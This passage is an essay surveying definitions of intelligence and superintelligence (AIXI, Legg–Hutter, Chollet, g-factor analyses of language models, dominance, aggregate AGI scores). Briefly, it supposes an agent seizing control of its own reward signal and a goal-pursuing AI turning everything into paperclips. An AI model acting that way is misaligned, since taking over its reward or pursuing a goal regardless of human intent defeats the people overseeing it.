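The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment $\mu$ as one it might be in, with the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as its initial probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and rules out environments that conflict with what it has seen. It then considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

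Legg and Hutter call AIXI a "super intelligent agent", and it is probably the most precise description of a superintelligence that anyone has given. It can't be built, because it depends on complexities that no algorithm can compute, and even if these were known, the calculation would take far too long. It is unclear how people would compare with AIXI. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very high on their measure of intelligence, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

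*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a "twin sister" of AIXI, an agent that always chooses the action with the least expected reward. The twin has to predict the world as well as AIXI does, because finding the worst action in every situation is as hard as finding the best. Yet it gets the lowest score of any agent, so by this measure it is the least intelligent agent possible, although it understands everything that AIXI understands.

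The AI researcher Richard Ngo defines intelligence in a way that avoids this result. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) objects that definitions like Legg's combine knowing how to do a task with being motivated to do it well, or what the summary *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles* calls "the motivation to actually apply that ability". He uses "intelligence" only for the know-how. On his definition AIXI and its twin are equally intelligent, which seems right. The distinction would also matter for real machines. Ngo's definition would count a system as a superintelligence if it could outdo every human scientist but had no motivation to do research, even though it might perform unremarkably on a test.

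### How the choice of language changes the ranking

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language. Poker takes fewer bits to describe in a language designed for card games than in one designed for geometry. Since this length determines the environment's weight, two people who use different languages can disagree about which agent is more intelligent.

Suppose there are only three environments: a coin game, a maze and a card game. (Real environments would take far more than six bits to describe.) Agent A is excellent at the coin game and poor at the others, and agent B is the other way round.

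| Environment | Complexity in the old language | Complexity in the new language | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 bits | 6 bits | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Maze | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Card game | 6 bits | 4 bits | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the old language the weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, and A is the more intelligent:

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{4} + \frac{0.1}{16} + \frac{0.1}{64} \approx 0.233 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.3}{4} + \frac{0.9}{16} + \frac{0.9}{64} \approx 0.145$$

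In the new language the coin game becomes the most complex of the three, and B overtakes A:

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{64} + \frac{0.1}{4} + \frac{0.1}{16} \approx 0.045 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.3}{64} + \frac{0.9}{4} + \frac{0.9}{16} \approx 0.286$$

Neither agent has changed, and each still does exactly as well in each environment as before.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They pointed out that any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the interpreter's length, to any complexity. But each bit doubles or halves a weight. In the example, no complexity changes by more than four bits, yet that is enough to change a weight by a factor of 16. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the choice was limited to simple languages.

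Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be if one doesn't. They worked with a slightly wider class of environments and counted later rewards for less than earlier ones, but otherwise used the same measure. In their notation, $\xi$ is a "universal mixture", a weighting that gives every environment in the class some positive weight, and choosing a language amounts to choosing a mixture. $\Upsilon_\xi$ is intelligence measured with $\xi$, and its lowest and highest possible values are $\underline{\Upsilon}_\xi$ and $\overline{\Upsilon}_\xi$. The agent $\pi^*_\xi$ is the AIXI that uses $\xi$ for its initial probabilities. They proved that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, however small:

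- For any mixture $\xi$ there is a mixture $\xi'$ such that $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi^*_{\xi'}) < \underline{\Upsilon}_\xi + \varepsilon$. An AIXI with the wrong initial probabilities can be almost as unintelligent as an agent can be.
- For any AIXI $\pi^*_\xi$ there is a mixture $\xi'$ such that $\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi^*_\xi) \le \varepsilon$ while $\overline{\Upsilon}_{\xi'} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. Changing the measure instead of the agent has the same effect.
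- For any computable policy $\pi$ there is a mixture $\xi'$ such that $\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi) > \overline{\Upsilon}_{\xi'} - \varepsilon$. Any behaviour that a computer could produce, including doing nothing at all, comes out as nearly the most intelligent possible.

The proof about changing the measure uses an environment built around AIXI's first action. An agent that starts with that action goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever, and an agent that starts with any other action goes to "heaven", where the reward is always 1. If this environment has 99 per cent of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

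The other two results use what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow a particular policy. The policy can be any computable one, such as doing nothing. The prior gives high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives it no reward ever again once it departs. If AIXI starts out about 99 per cent sure that it is in this environment, it expects less than 0.01 from any departure, so it follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Because it never departs, it never discovers that it wouldn't have been punished. In Leike and Hutter's example, an AIXI that has to predict a string of bits gets only a third of them right with a bad enough prior, whereas random guessing would get about half right.

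Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is only a "relative theory" of intelligence. They agree that these languages are unnatural, but excluding them requires saying what makes a language natural, which is hard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify the natural ones by how easily languages simulate one another, but the average he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short interpreter doesn't help either, because the language behind a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only about seven extra bits to run any program from the original language.

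The Legg–Hutter measure was the most promising answer to Majumdar's complaint that generality means nothing until somebody specifies the mix of tasks. It weights tasks by their simplicity, but how simple a task is depends on the language used to describe it. The score is well defined once someone chooses a language, though it isn't the neutral scale that the name "universal intelligence" suggests.

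Some comparisons come out the same in any language. An agent that earned 0.95 in each of the three environments above would score about 0.312 in both languages and beat A and B in both. If a machine does better than people in every environment being considered, the weights make no difference. Those environments can't include all computable ones, however. Leike and Hutter also proved that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Wherever two agents would act differently in a way that affects their rewards, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses driving as an example. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads, though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. A superintelligence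 can therefore beat people in every environment only if the set of environments is limited, as it is by Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest".

### No free lunch

Giving up on simplicity and weighting all environments equally, so as not to favour any of them, doesn't work. It is impossible with infinitely many environments, because equal weights would add up to infinity, and with finitely many it gives every agent the same score.

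Suppose an environment is a hidden string of three bits. The agent guesses the bits one at a time and sees each one after guessing it. Whatever the agent has seen so far, half of the strings still possible continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method of guessing gets an average of 1.5 bits right over the eight possible strings. For example, a "repeater" guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit it saw, while a "switcher" guesses 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit. Both average 1.5 bits, but they do well on different strings. The repeater gets all three bits of 000 right and none of 101, while the switcher gets all of 010 right and none of 111.

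This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) proves a similar result for a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that uses only finite state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory. Some critics conclude that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure doesn't use.

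The three-bit example shows that this answer is correct. If the two simplest strings, 000 and 111, each get a weight of 1/4 and the other six share the remaining half equally, the repeater averages about 1.83 correct guesses and the switcher about 1.17. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defends a general bias towards simplicity, arguing that it lets an algorithm succeed in all interesting problem domains. But the repeater wins only because somebody chose to give constant strings more weight. In a world where most things alternated, the switcher would be more intelligent. On this view, intelligence depends partly on how well an agent fits the world it lives in. This doesn't rule out superintelligence, because a machine and its human rivals live in the same world.

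### Chollet's rival definition

The definitions so far measure intelligence by how well an agent does. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is a mistake, because developers can get as much skill as they like at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has met along with the right response, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to cope with anything unlike what it had stored.

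According to Chollet, chess misleads people about intelligence because humans have to learn the game to play it well, and the ability to learn chess is useful for learning much else. But Deep Blue's programmers put the skill in directly, so its play was a product of their intelligence and didn't show that the program had any of its own.

He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Of two systems that start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent is the one that ends up more skilled. In simplified form, his measure is

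$$I = \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}} \left[\, \text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{GD}{P + E}\right) \right]$$

$P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contained before training. $E$ is experience, the relevant new information it received during training. $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, roughly the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the best answer to the training examples supplies. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the different courses of training the system might go through, and those that don't bring it to the required skill contribute zero. "Value" is how much we care about the task.

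Suppose a person and a machine both reach a skill of 1 at a task with a value of 1. The person starts with a tenth of the solution, gets three tenths from practice and has to work out the remaining six tenths, so the score is $0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5$. The machine also starts with a tenth, but its many training examples supply another eight tenths, leaving one tenth to work out. Its score is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) \approx 0.11$. By Chollet's measure, the person is more than thirteen times as intelligent as the machine, although they perform the task equally well.

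The idea has a long history. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that people call children gifted because they learn fast, not because they know a lot. Legg and Hutter discuss Woodrow's definition too, and ask whether a young child, who learns faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who makes fewer mistakes.

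Legg and Hutter exclude efficiency from their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, nobody would think it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But this argument concerns computing power, while Chollet is mainly concerned with information. Legg and Hutter note that their measure does reward agents that learn quickly from data.

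Legg and Hutter's real disagreement with Chollet is about built-in knowledge. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in a huge table. Many people feel that such a machine wouldn't be intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" how an agent works if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter show that an agent could come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's responses for enough of the first steps and then acting in any way afterwards. On Chollet's definition, that agent would score close to zero because it starts with nearly the whole solution and has nothing left to learn.

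Neither side is clearly wrong. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. If the question is whether a machine could outmanoeuvre its makers, its performance matters however it was achieved, but Chollet's measure is the better guide to how the machine will handle a problem on which nobody has any data.

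It is also hard to test. Chollet proposed a set of grid puzzles called ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), which require no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and shapes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure the ability to solve one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

Superintelligence still makes sense on Chollet's definition, but only relative to a scope of tasks. He thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all agents on one absolute scale. But he sees no reason why human efficiency should be the maximum, and says a machine that generalised better than people, or over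 a wider scope, would have "intelligence beyond that of humans".

### How a goal-reaching superintelligence could be foolish

None of these definitions requires an agent to have sensible goals. *General purpose intelligence* points out that AIXI will pursue any utility function it is given, so an agent with the highest possible score could spend eternity making paperclips. Russell uses this notion of intelligence himself but finds the result unsatisfactory, and he wrote in a short piece for the website Edge that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". The paperclip machine may invent incredible technologies, but he calls its decisions "just plain dumb". AI researchers tend to reply that the decisions are fine and that only the utility function is wrong, which they say isn't the system's fault. Russell answers that if a person behaved that way, we would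 say it was the person's fault.

In Legg and Hutter's framework the question can't come up, because the reward comes from outside and the agent can't influence what earns it. They admit that this is artificial. An agent in the real world might get control of its own reward signal, and they say the perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

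An agent can also have a very high Legg–Hutter score and still be very bad at things people care about. Suppose the shortest description of some environment, say a company with its staff, customers and competitors, is 1,000 bits long, which is surely a large underestimate. Its weight is then $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. An agent that did superbly in simple environments but always bankrupted the company would lose at most that much from its score. Most of Bostrom's "domains of interest" are at least as complicated, so an agent can be superintelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure but not by his. Bostrom's definition also leaves some room for incompetence, since he allows that a superintelligent agent might lack "full instrumental rationality in every domain".

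Under Chollet's definition, a highly skilled machine could still be foolish if its skills don't transfer to new situations. Suppose a machine has learned the law from fifty million cases and beats every lawyer in the country, and then parliament replaces the statutes. If the machine needs millions of new cases before it is useful again, a competent solicitor who has spent a weekend reading the new act will beat it. The machine was superhuman at law by any test of performance until the statutes changed, but in Chollet's sense it may never have been very intelligent. Conversely, a machine that was superintelligent in his sense might at first lose at chess to a child, because it had never played.

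## Whether intelligence is one quantity or many

If intelligence were a single quantity, like height, we could rank any two agents by it, and a superintelligence would have much more of it than any human. Legg and Hutter tried to define such a quantity, but their ranking of agents depends on the choice of programming language. Psychologists have a different candidate, g, which they found by studying people's test scores.

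### What g measures

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People with strong verbal skills, for example, tend to have better spatial skills and memories. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, explained this pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between two mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other and 1 means that they predict them perfectly.

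Suppose that a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, which means imagining how an object would look from another side. The simplest factor model assumes that person $i$ has one level of g, written $g_i$, and that this person's score on test $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Scores and g are both in standard deviations above or below the average. The "loading" $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test reflects g, and $e_{ij}$ is everything peculiar to that person on that test, such as luck or practice. If these peculiarities are unrelated to each other and to g, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. A statistician who sees only the correlations can therefore work backwards. Say the correlation is 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 between vocabulary and rotation, and 0.42 between arithmetic and rotation.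 Then

$$\lambda_{\text{vocabulary}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42}} = 0.8$$

and the same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for rotation. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for, which here is 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about 50 per cent on average. For real tests, Ilić and Gignac give a figure of 40 to 50 per cent. With more than three tests the loadings rarely fit exactly, so a computer looks for the closest fit.

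Many researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. It usually gives a higher percentage because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. For these three tests, it would be about 66 per cent.

A factor describes differences within a group. If everybody scored ten points higher on the vocabulary test, the correlations would stay the same and so would everyone's g. The factor also need not correspond to anything in the brain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single cause that would explain it, such as nerve speed. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the regularity could arise without such a cause. If the mind contained thousands of small, unrelated processes and each test used a random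 half of them, any two tests would share about half their processes, and their scores would correlate at 0.5, much as real scores do.

### Extrapolating g

Pinker rejects superintelligence but defends g as a measure of differences between people, and Constantin thought he couldn't easily do both. As Aaronson reports her argument, g accounts for much of the variation in scores on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. It may therefore measure something real enough to make sense well beyond the highest human level, even if not to infinity. Researchers have also found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer, which gives the argument some support, but each of those factors compares only members of the same species.

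Pinker replied that g is "completely irrelevant to AI". He compared it to the overall rating that the magazine Consumer Reports gives to cars. A single rating makes sense because a car with a more powerful engine often has better suspension and a better sound system too. But the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and imagining a car with an impossibly high rating doesn't help anyone build one. He added that if superintelligence meant an extremely high IQ, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any human.

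The digit-recalling program is a good objection to extrapolating g. In people, a good memory for digits tends to go with good reasoning, so a digit test is some evidence of reasoning ability. The program can only recall digits, so its score isn't evidence of any other ability. A machine's IQ therefore can't show that it has more of what g measures in people. But the car comparison suggests a way around this problem, because a car that beat every other car on engine, suspension, sound and everything else would be a better car whether or not the overall rating measures anything real.

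Aaronson, who didn't defend g either, argued that the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit, because the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy restricted its size, and because evolution never selected people for skill at algebraic number theory. This is a reason to expect that minds could exceed ours in many ways, but not a reason to expect that a single number would measure the difference.

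### General factors among AI models

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, but early results differed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 language models that found three factors, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac then analysed 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, using their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. A single factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, more than g does in people. They called this factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

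More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also found one large factor. Zhu's analysis uses a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
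| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (principal component) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of the variance the tests share |

Much of this agreement may arise because newer AI models tend to be better at everything. Vocabulary and shoe size would similarly correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen, because both increase with age. Zhu found that a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. After he removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although 96 models are too few to be sure how large the drop is. Krakauer made a similar correction, and his figure fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A weaker general factor seems to remain among models of the same age.

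Another difficulty is that many models are slightly altered copies of others. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct for this in an analysis of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. It still found a strong general factor, along with a smaller factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, while most of the smaller ones hardly depended on it. Some training methods were associated with better instruction-following but worse results on a test of informal reasoning, so developers can apparently trade one ability for another. When the models were ranked by the corrected general factor, about 90 per cent of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one stayed in the top hundredth. A single number may therefore be least reliable for the best systems.

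Zhu also tested whether one number is enough for prediction. He hid the scores on one benchmark and tried to predict them from the other eleven. For benchmarks of paid professional work, a simple average of the others explained 77 per cent of the variance, and a version with three factors explained 81 per cent. This small improvement disappeared when he used prediction methods based on decision trees.

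The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index of general capability. In its data, benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as strongly (a median of 0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in the scores that the main component leaves out. That component explains about half of the variance, and a second one is barely distinguishable from chance. Models that score high on the second component are good at using computers to carry out tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

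The post offers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if skills transferred freely.

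Even a deep factor among AI models would not give a scale for comparing them with people, because these analyses include only models. Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 40 on a set of puzzles and 60, 70 and 80 on a science exam. A single factor describes these scores perfectly. But a person who scores 90 on the puzzles and 50 on the exam would rank above all three models on the puzzles and below them on the exam, so there is no sensible place for that person on the models' scale.

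### Strange intelligence

In an email discussion with Pinker, the writer Richard Hanania suggested that arguments about g had primed people to imagine intelligence as one line running through all species and machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model and reject it. The model places narrow AI below humans, AGI level with them and superintelligence above them. "Linear" refers to this ranking, not the speed of progress. Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion may draw a curve that rises steeply, but its vertical axis must still measure a single quantity.

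Chilson and Schwitzgebel think "human level" is a poor mark to put on such a line. It moves, since people regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until computers mastered it. It is also vague, for much the same reason that Majumdar called generality undefined. A total score depends on which tasks are included and how much each one counts, and many choices are about equally plausible. The mark also favours our own species. People learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, and they can't sense electrical fields in water as some animals do. Almost all of a person's plans would fail at the bottom of the sea, much as a chatbot's would if someone left its server in a desert without power.

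These problems would be less serious if scientists had found one capacity behind success at all these tasks, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that they have. Like the psychologist Howard Gardner, they think humans have a set of more specific abilities. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes sophisticated processing, yet there is no obvious reason to class it with solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out of a measure of general intelligence omits a large part of human thought, but including it makes the measure a composite that someone else could put together differently.

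Their own definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they don't weight the goals and environments, so they don't calculate a total. They say that reducing intelligence to one number loses a lot of information when different abilities are weakly correlated. The correlations are strong among AI models, so one number is a fair summary for comparing two chatbots, but a much worse one for comparing a chatbot with a person.

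They distinguish "familiar" from "strange" intelligence instead of placing all intelligence on a single line. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in its behavior or its inner workings. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest so far, because it shares neither our biology nor our evolutionary history. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Even within one area, it may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make.

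Whether intelligence is one quantity or many affects what we can conclude from a machine's mistakes. Researchers can change a photograph in ways people can't see and make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, get it wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to patterns in the image that people can't see, so the mistakes come from an unfamiliar method of recognising things. Critics had taken them to mean that the classifiers had never learned the concepts behind the labels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody regards as proof that humans lack general intelligence. On the linear model, a machine that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle must be far below us, whereas on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's model it has a blind spot and may still be outstanding at other things. Likewise, a high score on an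 IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

They are right about isolated errors, but a blunder is still evidence about the ability it involves. A machine that keeps failing at some kind of task, however people present it, is bad at that task. One such weakness would disqualify it under Good's definition, though not necessarily under Bostrom's.

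Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose abandoning the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. They argue that every mind is narrow in some ways and general in others, and they expect machines to become extremely capable without first resembling humans overall. This is a good reason not to treat AGI as a step that must come before superintelligence. They also think that a machine with superhuman strengths and subhuman gaps, which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a savant system, is much likelier than one that beats people at virtually everything. Even if a machine without gaps is unlikely, as they forecast, the idea of one could still be coherent.

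### Dominance

One mind can be more intelligent than another even if there is no single scale of intelligence. In a footnote, Häggström describes intelligence as multidimensional and says that increasing it means improving along one or more dimensions without getting worse along any other. We can compare two minds in the same way, and say that one dominates the other if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. Most pairs of people can't be ranked like this. Einstein was better at physics than Austen but worse at writing novels, so neither dominated the other. But a claim that a machine is superintelligent only requires comparing the machine with each person, not ranking people against each other.

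Suppose that a human and two machines have scores out of ten for mathematics, writing, planning and persuasion, in that order:

| | Human | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9, 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 9 | 5.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Minimum | 5 | 9 | 1 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so for machine B it is $\sqrt[4]{9 \times 9 \times 9 \times 1} \approx 5.2$. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of the four values of $1/\text{score}$, and a low score lowers it even more.

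Machine A dominates the human and comes out ahead by every method. Changing the weights would not alter this, because a weighted average of 9s is always 9. Machine B is well ahead on the mean and barely ahead on the geometric mean, but it loses on the harmonic mean and the minimum. It would also lose on the ordinary mean if persuasion counted for more than half of the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies fully to machine B, because nothing about machine B or the human determines which method is right, but it has much less force against machine A.

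Dominance also avoids a problem with units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that benchmark scores usually show which of two systems is better but not by how much. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten isn't 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who gets four. A combined index such as Epoch AI's has the same problem, because the size of its steps depends on an assumed curve relating capability to scores, and other curves can fit the data just as well. Dominance depends only on which system ranks higher in each ability, so Machine A would still dominate if someone stretched the scale for persuasion and left the others alone.

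Dominance does require a list of abilities, and the result can depend on how finely the list divides them. Suppose a machine scores 10 in algebra and 6 in geometry, while a person scores 7 in both. If the list has one entry for mathematics and averages the two scores, the machine is ahead by 8 to 7. If algebra and geometry have separate entries, the machine no longer dominates. A list long enough to include recognising one's own mother's footsteps would probably prevent any machine from dominating any person. At the extreme, Leike and Hutter's proof rules out dominance across all computable environments. Dominance therefore avoids Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weights, but their complaint about arbitrary lists still has some force.

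Dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. A machine that equalled the human on three abilities and scored 5.1 on the fourth would dominate without greatly exceeding the human on any of them. And because he requires superiority in only "virtually all" domains, a machine that was worse than humans at some trivial ability would not dominate but could still satisfy his definition.

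### Adding up an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues give each machine a single score based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities. The theory puts general intelligence, or g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The score gives equal weight to ten abilities from the middle level, and a machine counts as AGI if it scores 100 per cent. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

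GPT-5's profile was very uneven. It scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning about new problems, 4 for working memory, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Because the total is an ordinary mean, a strength in one area can hide a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia if the missing 10 per cent were long-term memory, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

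The mean is less misleading at the threshold. Each ability can contribute at most 10 per cent, so exceptional mathematical ability can't make up for a poor memory, and a machine reaches 100 per cent only with full marks in all ten. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, this definition requires parity with an educated adult in every ability. Because of the cap, the score also can't measure superintelligence. A machine that matches an educated adult in every ability gets 100 per cent, and it would get the same score if it also far surpassed every mathematician who ever lived. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words.

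Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, penalises uneven profiles directly. He uses a family of averages that depend on a number $p$:

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores on $n$ abilities. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. The lower $p$ is, the less a high score can make up for a low one. Fourati's final score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to 1. Machine B in the example above gets about 5.1 and only just beats the human.

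In Fourati's calculation, GPT-5 has an ordinary mean of 58 per cent, a geometric mean of 16, a harmonic mean of 0 and a final score of 24. GPT-4 has an ordinary mean of 27 and a final score of 7. Fourati supports the lower figure for GPT-5 by pointing out that GPT-5 Pro solved about 18 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's test, and that this result is closer to 24 than to 58. But this is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

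The geometric mean has a more serious weakness. A single zero score would make the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. GPT-5 has one zero among its ten scores, so replacing zeros with one thousandth instead would have multiplied its geometric mean by $1000^{1/10} \approx 2$, without any change in GPT-5 itself.

Fourati justifies the penalty by saying that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. Whether they do varies with the task. If each job needs only one of the four abilities in the example, machine B beats the human at three jobs in four, and the mean describes it reasonably well. If every job needs all four, B fails at all of them, and the minimum describes it better. Sometimes one ability can partly replace another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving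 it very long texts to hold in its working memory. This can work for an entire codebase, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up weeks of context.

### An explosion without a single scale

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion seems to need a single scale of intelligence, because each machine in it designs a more intelligent one. The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument without such a scale in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He replaced intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one where any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate.

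Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself at designing AI. After 25 generations, this skill has grown almost elevenfold. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), the skill levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. The argument therefore depends on how quickly gains in this one skill shrink, which is a narrower question than whether intelligence is a single thing.

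Since such machines might improve at nothing else, Chalmers also requires the self-amplifying capacity to correlate with other capacities we care about. This correlation would follow easily in Epoch AI's deep world, but in the contingent world each of those capacities would need separate work. A machine that was superb at designing AI might be able to do that work itself, though, as Pinker points out, experiments take time.

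## What the prefix "super" requires

Most of the difficulties so far have come from the word "intelligence", but "super" may add its own assumptions. To call a mind superintelligent, we might need to know what intelligence is. Minds better than ours would also have to be possible, and might have to differ from ours in kind, not only in degree.

### Doing without a full definition

Some AI researchers refuse to predict when machines will reach human-level intelligence because they think the phrase has no clear meaning. Pat Hayes, a past president of the AI society AAAI, gave this reason when asked for a date. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies in the institute's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) that precise definitions usually come at the end of research. Mathematicians did very well with numbers before the twentieth century, when "number" was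 first defined in the modern sense.

Muehlhauser's main example is the self-driving car. People had talked about such cars since the 1930s without settling whether the term covered a car that followed a buried cable, or the Navlab car that crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself for 98.2 per cent of the trip. Engineers made progress anyway, because they could measure accident rates and how long a car ran without help. But he grants that a term is useless if it carries no information.

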